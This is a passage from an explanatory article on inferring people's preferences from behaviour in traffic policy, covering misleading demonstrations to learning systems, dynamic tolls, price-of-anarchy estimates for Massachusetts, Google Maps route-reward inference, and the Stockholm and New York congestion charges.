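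For example, two residents might each show a signal controller how long the main road's green light should last, and the controller might adopt the average. One resident wants 30 seconds and the other wants 50, so honest demonstrations lead to 40. If the second resident demonstrates 70 instead, the average becomes 50, which is what that resident wants. The first resident can respond by exaggerating in the other direction. If the controller accepts anything from 10 to 80 seconds, they end up demonstrating 10 and 80. The result is 45 seconds, which depends entirely on the controller's limits.

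Maximum entropy IRL has the same weakness because it matches the average features of all the demonstrations. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a computer can find the most effective misleading demonstration in polynomial time, so computational difficulty offers little protection.

A better inference method would not remove the incentive to give misleading demonstrations. A demonstration that matters only for what the machine learns from it is a kind of vote, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voters who gain by lying applies. Choosing the outcome partly at random helps little, because the only such rules that never reward misleading demonstrations are random mixtures of rules under which one person decides or only two outcomes are possible. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism avoids this result by using payments, which this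 model excludes.

### When misleading is costly

Demonstrations are more trustworthy if people have to live with what they demonstrate. Suppose each resident runs the signal for a while before the controller takes over, and a resident's loss is the square of the difference between the actual green time and the one they want. If the resident's own turn counts $h$ times as much to them as the controller's later operation, and the first resident is honest, the second does best by demonstrating

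$$50 + \frac{10}{2h + 0.5} \text{ seconds}.$$

This is 70 seconds if the turn doesn't matter ($h = 0$), 54 if it matters as much as the later operation, and 51 if it matters five times as much.

When people choose between separate options instead of points on a scale, they have no incentive to mislead if demonstrating a worse option loses them enough reward. Suppose a person's best option is at least 1 point better than any worse one, and the machine's later choice can make a difference of at most 10 points. Fickinger and colleagues show that honesty is then always best if the demonstration counts more than 10 times as much as the later choice.

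Smaller personal consequences also discourage people from misleading the machine. When three people vote on three options, a misleading vote can be worthwhile for a third of possible preferences. That share falls to a ninth if people also experience the option they vote for, with the same weight as the final result. In a simulated grid world, the person trying to mislead the machine became honest once the demonstration counted about 100 times as much as the machine's behaviour, and total welfare rose.

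These conditions are hard to meet for a controller that will run for years. If the demonstrations must count 10 times as much as the later operation, the residents might have to run the signals themselves for 10 years before the controller takes over for one year.

The same paper discusses Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within a day, users who wanted to provoke it had trained it to make racist comments. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where writing such messages has consequences.

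Ordinary commuters have little reason to misrepresent their preferences, because a driver who wants to seem unhurried has to spend more time on the road, and one driver among 10,000 has almost no influence on a toll. The risk of manipulation is greater when a delivery company controls a thousand vans, or when a city infers each household's preferences separately and uses them to set that household's price or priority.

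### When preferences really change

An incentive can also change what people want. Suppose that after two years of the $12 toll, all drivers have come to value the quieter drive on road A as much as saving 10 minutes a trip. The share on road B then falls from a half to a third. A city that assumes drivers care only about time and money will infer that a minute is now worth $0.30 to them instead of $0.40, even though no driver is pretending.

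If the city keeps repeating its calculation, the toll will fall to $8 and the even split will return. The inferred value of time will settle at about $0.27 a minute, even though drivers still value a minute at $0.40. If the city uses the lower figure to decide whether to build a faster road elsewhere, it will underestimate the benefit.

The city could test whether drivers are acting strategically by promising to keep the toll fixed for a year, whatever they do. Drivers who had avoided road B only to bring down the next toll would return to it, while those who had come to prefer road A would stay there. This test doesn't separate a new preference from a habit, and it works only if drivers believe the promise.

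The city also has to decide which preferences to judge the toll by, and more accurate inference would not settle that choice. If it uses what drivers wanted beforehand, those who now like road A are still losing time. If it uses what they want now, the toll looks better partly because it changed their tastes. A planner who maximises only people's satisfaction afterwards has a reason to favour incentives that make them want whatever is easiest to provide.

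The methods above do not address this problem. Helou mentions research on performative prediction, where predictions change the outcomes they predict, but keeps the agent's reward function fixed. Zhang and colleagues let agents learn new behaviour in their tax simulation, but each agent's underlying trait stays the same.

### How much data the city needs

To infer each driver's value of time, a city needs records of who drove where, when and at what price. These records can also reveal where people live, work and get medical treatment. The social world model needs similarly detailed data, because it infers traits from each agent's movements.

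A toll can often work with much less. Jalota, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences*, adjust tolls using only the number of cars on each road. If road $e$ has a capacity of $c_e$ cars and carries $x_e$, its toll $\tau_e$ changes to

$$\max\big(0,\; \tau_e + k\,(x_e - c_e)\big),$$

where $k$ determines the size of the steps. The toll rises when the road is over capacity and falls when it is under. On our two roads, the city could treat half of all drivers as road B's capacity and raise the toll by $0.20 for each percentage point above it. Starting from zero, the toll would go to $10, $11.67 and $11.94, approaching the correct $12 although the city never estimates the value of a minute.

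Jalota and colleagues assume that drivers' destinations and values of time vary from day to day but follow a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the tolls. Under this assumption, the gap between the average daily cost over $T$ days and the lowest possible cost shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. They also prove that no method can guarantee a faster rate.

In a model of Sioux Falls where average values of time ranged from $5 to $100 an hour, tolls based on car counts led to lower costs than fixed tolls calculated from either the average for the whole population or the averages for separate groups. In longer runs, they also kept traffic closer to capacity. Most roads had no toll, and the highest tolls were between $2.40 and $2.70.

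These results are somewhat better than they would be in reality, because travel times in the model stay the same even when a road is over capacity. The adjustable tolls let some roads carry too many cars, and without the delays this would have caused, the measured cost was even lower than that of the best plan that kept within capacity.

Car counts are enough to reach a traffic target, but they don't show who has stopped travelling, who pays the toll or who can't use the other road. A city that wants to compensate the people who lose most needs some information about individuals, though it could ask only those who apply for a discount. Counts can also reveal individual behaviour when few people use a road. On a street with one house, the number of cars leaving each morning shows when that household is at home.

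## What have studies of real cities found?

Nobody knows real drivers' true rewards, so a study of a real city can only check whether its model predicts what people do. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues, 2018) uses recorded traffic in eastern Massachusetts to estimate how much time selfish driving wastes there, with separate assumptions at each step.

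### From speeds to traffic in eastern Massachusetts

Boston's regional planning organisation supplied the average speed on more than 13,000 road segments for every minute of 2012, along with the capacity of each road. Zhang and colleagues used these data to model three highway networks of increasing size:

| Network | Nodes | Road links | Pairs of origin and destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate highways | 8 | 24 | 56 |
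| Interstate and state highways | 22 | 74 | 462 |
| Wider region | 74 | 258 | 1,122 |

The data do not directly include the three quantities needed to calculate the price of anarchy: the number of cars on each road, the number of people who want to travel between each pair of places, and the rate at which travel time rises with traffic.

They calculated the number of cars with Greenshields's model, in which speed falls linearly as traffic gets denser. In the model's basic form, a road with a free speed of 60 miles an hour carries the most cars an hour when they drive at 30. It carries three quarters of that number both at 45 miles an hour, when traffic is light, and at 15, when the road is congested. A curve that predicts travel time from flow alone would give the same travel time in both cases.

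### Finding the delays that explain the traffic

Zhang and colleagues assume the traffic is in a Wardrop equilibrium, meaning that no route in use takes longer than any other route between the same two places. This is a Nash equilibrium with so many drivers that no single one affects travel times. The 1,700 commuters choosing between a main road and a back street were in such an equilibrium when both routes took 20 minutes.

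If $x^*_a$ is the equilibrium traffic on road $a$ and $t_a$ its travel time, then

$$\sum_a t_a(x^*_a)\,(x_a - x^*_a) \;\ge\; 0$$

for every other traffic pattern $x$ that serves the same trips. This is the fact behind the proof of the 4/3 bound: if travel times stayed as they are, no rearrangement of the traffic would lower the total. Mathematicians call it a variational inequality. Planners normally know the travel time functions and solve for the traffic. Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis (2013), in *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium using Inverse Optimization*, turned the problem around and solved for the functions that best explain observed traffic.

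Real traffic never satisfies the inequality exactly, so the method allows the left side to fall below zero by up to $\varepsilon$ and chooses the functions that minimize $\varepsilon$. Suppose an analyst counts 1,000 commuters on the main road and 700 on the back street. The back street is known to take 20 minutes and the empty main road 10, but the analyst has to guess how much delay every 100 cars add. If the guess is 0.8 minutes, the main road would take 18 minutes, and the 700 drivers on the back street could save 1,400 minutes in total by switching. If the guess is 1.2 minutes, the main road would take 22 minutes, and its 1,000 drivers could save 2,000 minutes in total by switching. Only the correct value, 1 minute, leaves no possible saving.

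With hundreds of roads, separate functions would leave too many unknowns. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that all roads share one curve $f$:

$$t_a(x_a) = t_a^0\, f\!\left(\frac{x_a}{m_a}\right),$$

where $t_a^0$ is the travel time on the empty road and $m_a$ is its capacity. The usual planning formula is $f(z) = 1 + 0.15\,z^4$, so a trip takes 15% longer at capacity and 3.4 times as long at twice the capacity. The researchers instead fit a polynomial that starts at 1 and never falls over the observed range of traffic, with a penalty that discourages erratic curves. The starting value settles the scale of the costs, which behaviour alone would leave open.

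### Estimating who travels where

The number of people who want to make each trip is harder to estimate. For the smallest network, the researchers looked for demands and route shares that together reproduce the observed flows. This step assumes that congestion doesn't affect which route people choose, which is least plausible at rush hour. For one pair of neighbouring nodes on an April evening, the method assigned 16% of drivers to a route that takes 21 minutes on empty roads, although another route takes 14. That is an equilibrium only if congestion adds 7 minutes more to the shorter route than to the longer one.

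For the two larger networks, Zhang and colleagues started from a rough estimate of demand, predicted the resulting traffic, and adjusted the demands to bring the prediction closer to the observed flows. The largest network has 258 flows but 1,122 demands, so many different sets of demands could fit about equally well. They acknowledge that the result depends heavily on the starting estimate. They also applied the delay curve from the smallest network, which contains only interstates, to all the other roads.

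They checked the method on a standard test model of Anaheim, California, which has 914 road links and a known delay curve and demands. With suitable settings, the inferred delay curve almost coincided with the true one. A polynomial of degree 3 did worse, as expected, because the true curve has degree 4. To test the demand adjustment, they changed each true demand at random by up to 20%. Seven rounds of adjustment more than halved the mismatch in traffic but moved the demands only slightly closer to the truth, so a good fit to the traffic is weak evidence that the demands are right. This test also took the delay curve as known, while in Massachusetts the researchers had to estimate both the curve and the demands.

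### How much time selfish driving wastes

Zhang and colleagues calculated the price of anarchy for the evening period of each day in April 2012. On the mid-sized network it was close to 1 on some days and above 2.2 on others, while on the largest network it varied less. The average over the month was about 1.5 on all three networks, so ideal routing would cut total travel time by about a third. In the standard model of Sioux Falls, the price of anarchy was about 1.005 at the median load.

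The average for Massachusetts may well be too high. The researchers calculated the selfish total from observed flows, but the ideal total by routing estimated demands. If the estimate misses some trips, the ideal total covers fewer trips than the selfish total, and the ratio rises above 1 even if every driver already takes the ideal route. The highest daily values are also suspect. Under the usual planning formula for delay, total travel time at equilibrium can't exceed about 2.15 times the optimum, so a value of 2.2 requires a steeper delay curve, traffic out of equilibrium or an error in the estimates.

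The bad days also differ between the two larger networks, although one is part of the other. The researchers attribute this to the additional routes in the larger network, but errors that differ between the two estimates would have the same effect. The researchers describe all their numbers as estimates because of inaccuracies in both the data and the models.

The method's most important weakness is its assumption that all drivers minimise travel time and have settled into an equilibrium. Suppose the 1,000 commuters on the main road like it enough to accept 2 extra minutes of travel. The main road then takes 22 minutes, so each 100 cars add 1.2 minutes, but the method still infers 1 minute. It would therefore estimate the price of anarchy as 1.08, when the true value, counting only travel time, is 1.13. Measured speeds could reveal such an error, but the method uses them only to calculate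 traffic flows and empty-road travel times.

Something besides physical delay may affect the inferred curves. They differ between months and times of day, and travel times react more strongly to traffic in peak periods. The researchers point to rush-hour congestion and seasonal travel patterns, but the curve is supposed to describe how a road responds to a given amount of traffic, which should change little between April and July.

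Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that a fitted model need not describe reality, as long as it predicts well. They prove that a model that explains past equilibria well will also explain new ones, under mild assumptions about where the data come from. That is enough to forecast next month's traffic under the present rules. But the price of anarchy also depends on how long trips would take under ideal routing, a traffic pattern that has never occurred.

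### Which roads to improve

Zhang and colleagues also ranked the roads of the smallest network by how much a small improvement to each would help, and three links came out on top whether the improvement was a shorter travel time or more capacity. However, they measured the benefit by the quantity that a Wardrop equilibrium minimises,

$$\sum_a \int_0^{x_a} t_a(s)\,ds,$$

which adds up the travel times as cars join each road one by one. This is not the total travel time, and the two can move in opposite directions.

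In Braess's example, opening an extra link to the city's 6,000 drivers lengthened every trip from 83 minutes to 92 but reduced the sum of integrals from 399,000 to 386,000. A city that chose road projects by this measure would have built the link. It should instead recalculate the equilibrium after each proposed improvement and compare total travel times.

The researchers suggest that navigation apps could recommend the ideal routes by adding to each road's travel time the delay that a driver there causes everyone else. They did not test this on drivers. For this to work, some drivers would have to accept a slower route than a competing app would offer, without the payment or toll that normally gives them a reason to.

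### Do drivers only want to save time?

Google has far more detailed evidence on what drivers want. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how its engineers inferred rewards for road segments from 110 million recorded routes, on a road network with about 200 million states. They then compared the best route under these rewards with the route that people took on other days. The table shows how often the two matched exactly:

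| Suggested route | Driving, worldwide | Two-wheelers, test cities |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest predicted route | 38.9% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-set penalties | 42.8% | 44.8% |
| Route with the highest inferred reward | 49.6% | 55.6% |

Compared with hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, the inferred rewards raised the share of exact route matches by about 16% for driving and 24% for mopeds and scooters. Most of the gain came from a richer description of the roads, including a separate adjustable reward for every segment. Choosing a better inference algorithm made much less difference.

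The fastest predicted route exactly matched fewer than four in ten driving trips, which casts doubt on the assumption in the Massachusetts study. The evidence is not conclusive, however. An exact match is a strict test, and the fastest route still overlapped with the actual one by 65% on average. The predicted times came from past traffic, so some drivers may have known a faster way that day. People also recorded these trips while using Google's navigation, and many were presumably following its directions, so the data probably partly reflect Google's earlier recommendations.

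An inferred reward can also reflect an error in the map rather than a preference. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate, and Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers regularly used the road. The method gave the road a large positive reward, which compensated for the error and improved the recommended route. But a planner who interpreted that reward as a preference would wrongly conclude that drivers liked the road itself.

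The engineers trained separate rewards for different regions, and the rewards for one region predicted routes less well in other regions. A value of time or comfort measured in one city may therefore not apply in another.

Google calculates the inferred reward of every segment in advance, stores the results, and uses them in an ordinary search for the best path when somebody asks for directions. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) reports that the new routes also did well in live experiments with users.

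The method is single-agent inference on a very large scale. It treats travel times as fixed, so it doesn't predict how traffic would change if everyone followed the new recommendations.

### Separating several motives

If drivers care about more than time, a city may want to know how much weight they give each motive. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) used GPS recordings of taxis in Shanghai and predicted their routes better than the usual statistical models of route choice. However, accurate predictions don't show that the weights behind them are correct.

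Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated the drivers; only the road network, with 714 segments, came from Shanghai. Each driver gave some weight to fuel use, comfort and travel time, where comfort meant slower roads. The researchers inferred these weights, which they could check because the drivers were simulated, and then compared the routes.

The inferred weights reproduced every driver's routes exactly, apart from ties, but some of the weights were wrong. One driver gave no weight to fuel, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to time, and the method returned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Cars burn less fuel on the faster roads in this network, so fuel use and travel time are correlated, and part of the weight on one can move to the other without changing any route. More recordings would not have helped, since the method already had each driver's complete policy.

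The error would matter if the two motives favored different routes, as they might if drivers switched to electric cars. These cars generally use more energy at high speed, so a driver who cares about energy might choose slower roads, while one who cares only about comfort and time would have no new reason to change. A city that had wrongly inferred a concern for fuel would predict a move to slower roads that didn't happen. To find the true weights, it would need to observe choices where the fastest route is not the most economical.

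### Crossing paths on a campus

Pedestrians react to each other more directly than drivers on a highway do. In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2025) used a laser scanner to record people at a busy campus intersection. They then inferred how much weight each person gave to getting closer to their destination, keeping a distance from others and avoiding effort. The method simulates how the pedestrians would walk in response to each other with a given set of weights, then adjusts the weights and repeats until the simulated walks resemble the recorded ones.

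In groups of three, the predicted positions were on average 0.26 metres from the true ones, compared with 0.40 metres for a method that infers one person's rewards at a time and 0.29 metres for the best of the other prediction methods. According to the paper's summary, the improvement over single-agent inference on these recordings was more than twofold, but the results show an error about a third smaller. The researchers also used older, sparser data sets, where the improvement was more than twofold but some prediction methods without explicit rewards did slightly better.

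The researchers constructed most of the encounters by combining real recordings of individual walks. After cleaning the data, they had 20 walks, five in each direction. They combined these into 500 groups of three, so each walk appears in 75 groups. No one could have met 75 different pairs of people during one crossing, so in most groups at least some of the people were not reacting to each other when the scanner recorded them, even though the method is meant to explain how people react to each other.

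The researchers split the data into a training set and a test set. Unless they kept each walk in only one set, many of the test walks also appeared in the training data in other combinations. The true rewards are unknown here, so the results support using the method to predict paths but provide little evidence about why people step aside.

### Charging drivers in Stockholm and New York

Some cities have changed drivers' incentives without inferring anyone's rewards. Stockholm tried a congestion charge from January to July 2006. On weekdays, drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor, depending on the hour, each time they crossed a ring around the inner city, up to 60 kronor a day. According to an evaluation by Jonas Eliasson and colleagues, traffic across the ring fell by about a fifth. Queuing times on the main approach roads fell by a third to a half, while traffic on an uncharged bypass rose by only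 a few percent. People with high incomes paid more on average because they drove into the centre more often.

When the trial ended, most of the traffic came back. A narrow majority of the city's voters then chose to keep the charge, but most of the surrounding municipalities that held votes rejected it. The charge became permanent in 2007. Support in Stockholm grew from about a third of residents before the trial to more than two thirds a few years after the charge returned.

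New York introduced its charge on January 5, 2025. Most car drivers pay $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street during the daytime, and less at night. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the charge, reported that about 10% fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year than it would have expected without the charge. Cody Cook and colleagues compared New York with other American cities using Google Maps data and found that speeds in the zone rose by more than 10% in the first months. Speeds also rose on roads outside the zone that drivers commonly use to reach it, so the charge didn't simply push congestion outwards.

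Drivers with low incomes can get half off the daytime charge after their first ten trips in a month. Paying full price for those ten trips matters most to people who have no practical alternative to driving. Polls in the city moved from opposition towards support after the charge began, as they had in Stockholm.

Neither city set its charge by inferring drivers' rewards. Stockholm's politicians chose the amounts with the help of traffic forecasts. In New York, state law required the charge to raise enough to support $15 billion of investment in public transport, and the governor lowered the planned toll from $15 to $9 before it started. These programmes show that charges can reduce traffic, but not whether inferring drivers' rewards would have led to better charges.

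Stockholm's congestion charge varied with the time of day, and the city switched it on, off and on again. Analysts can therefore compare several rules, which they could not do with data recorded under a single rule.

The Massachusetts model keeps the number of trips between each pair of places fixed and only changes their routes. Much of the benefit in Stockholm came from people who stopped driving across the ring, a response that a model with fixed demand cannot capture.

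The growth in public support is harder to interpret. Residents may have learned that the charge worked better than they expected, or they may have come to want a quieter city.

### Joining inference to policy

To set charges from inferred rewards, a city would have to combine two tasks that *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021), a review of the field, treats separately. In estimation, an analyst observes decisions and infers the objective behind them. In design, a planner chooses prices or incentives that make a desired decision optimal for the agents. Design methods usually assume that the planner already knows how the agents decide, so any error in the estimate carries over into the price.

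Researchers have applied estimation to electricity as well as traffic. Chan and colleagues describe how to use households' consumption patterns to estimate the utility they get from electricity. A power company could use such estimates to set prices that move demand away from the evening peak, but it would first have to observe households under more than one price.

None of these studies describes a city that infers its residents' objectives and then acts on them. Google Maps comes closest, but a company runs it, and it recommends the routes individual travellers seem to prefer, regardless of how much those routes delay everyone else.
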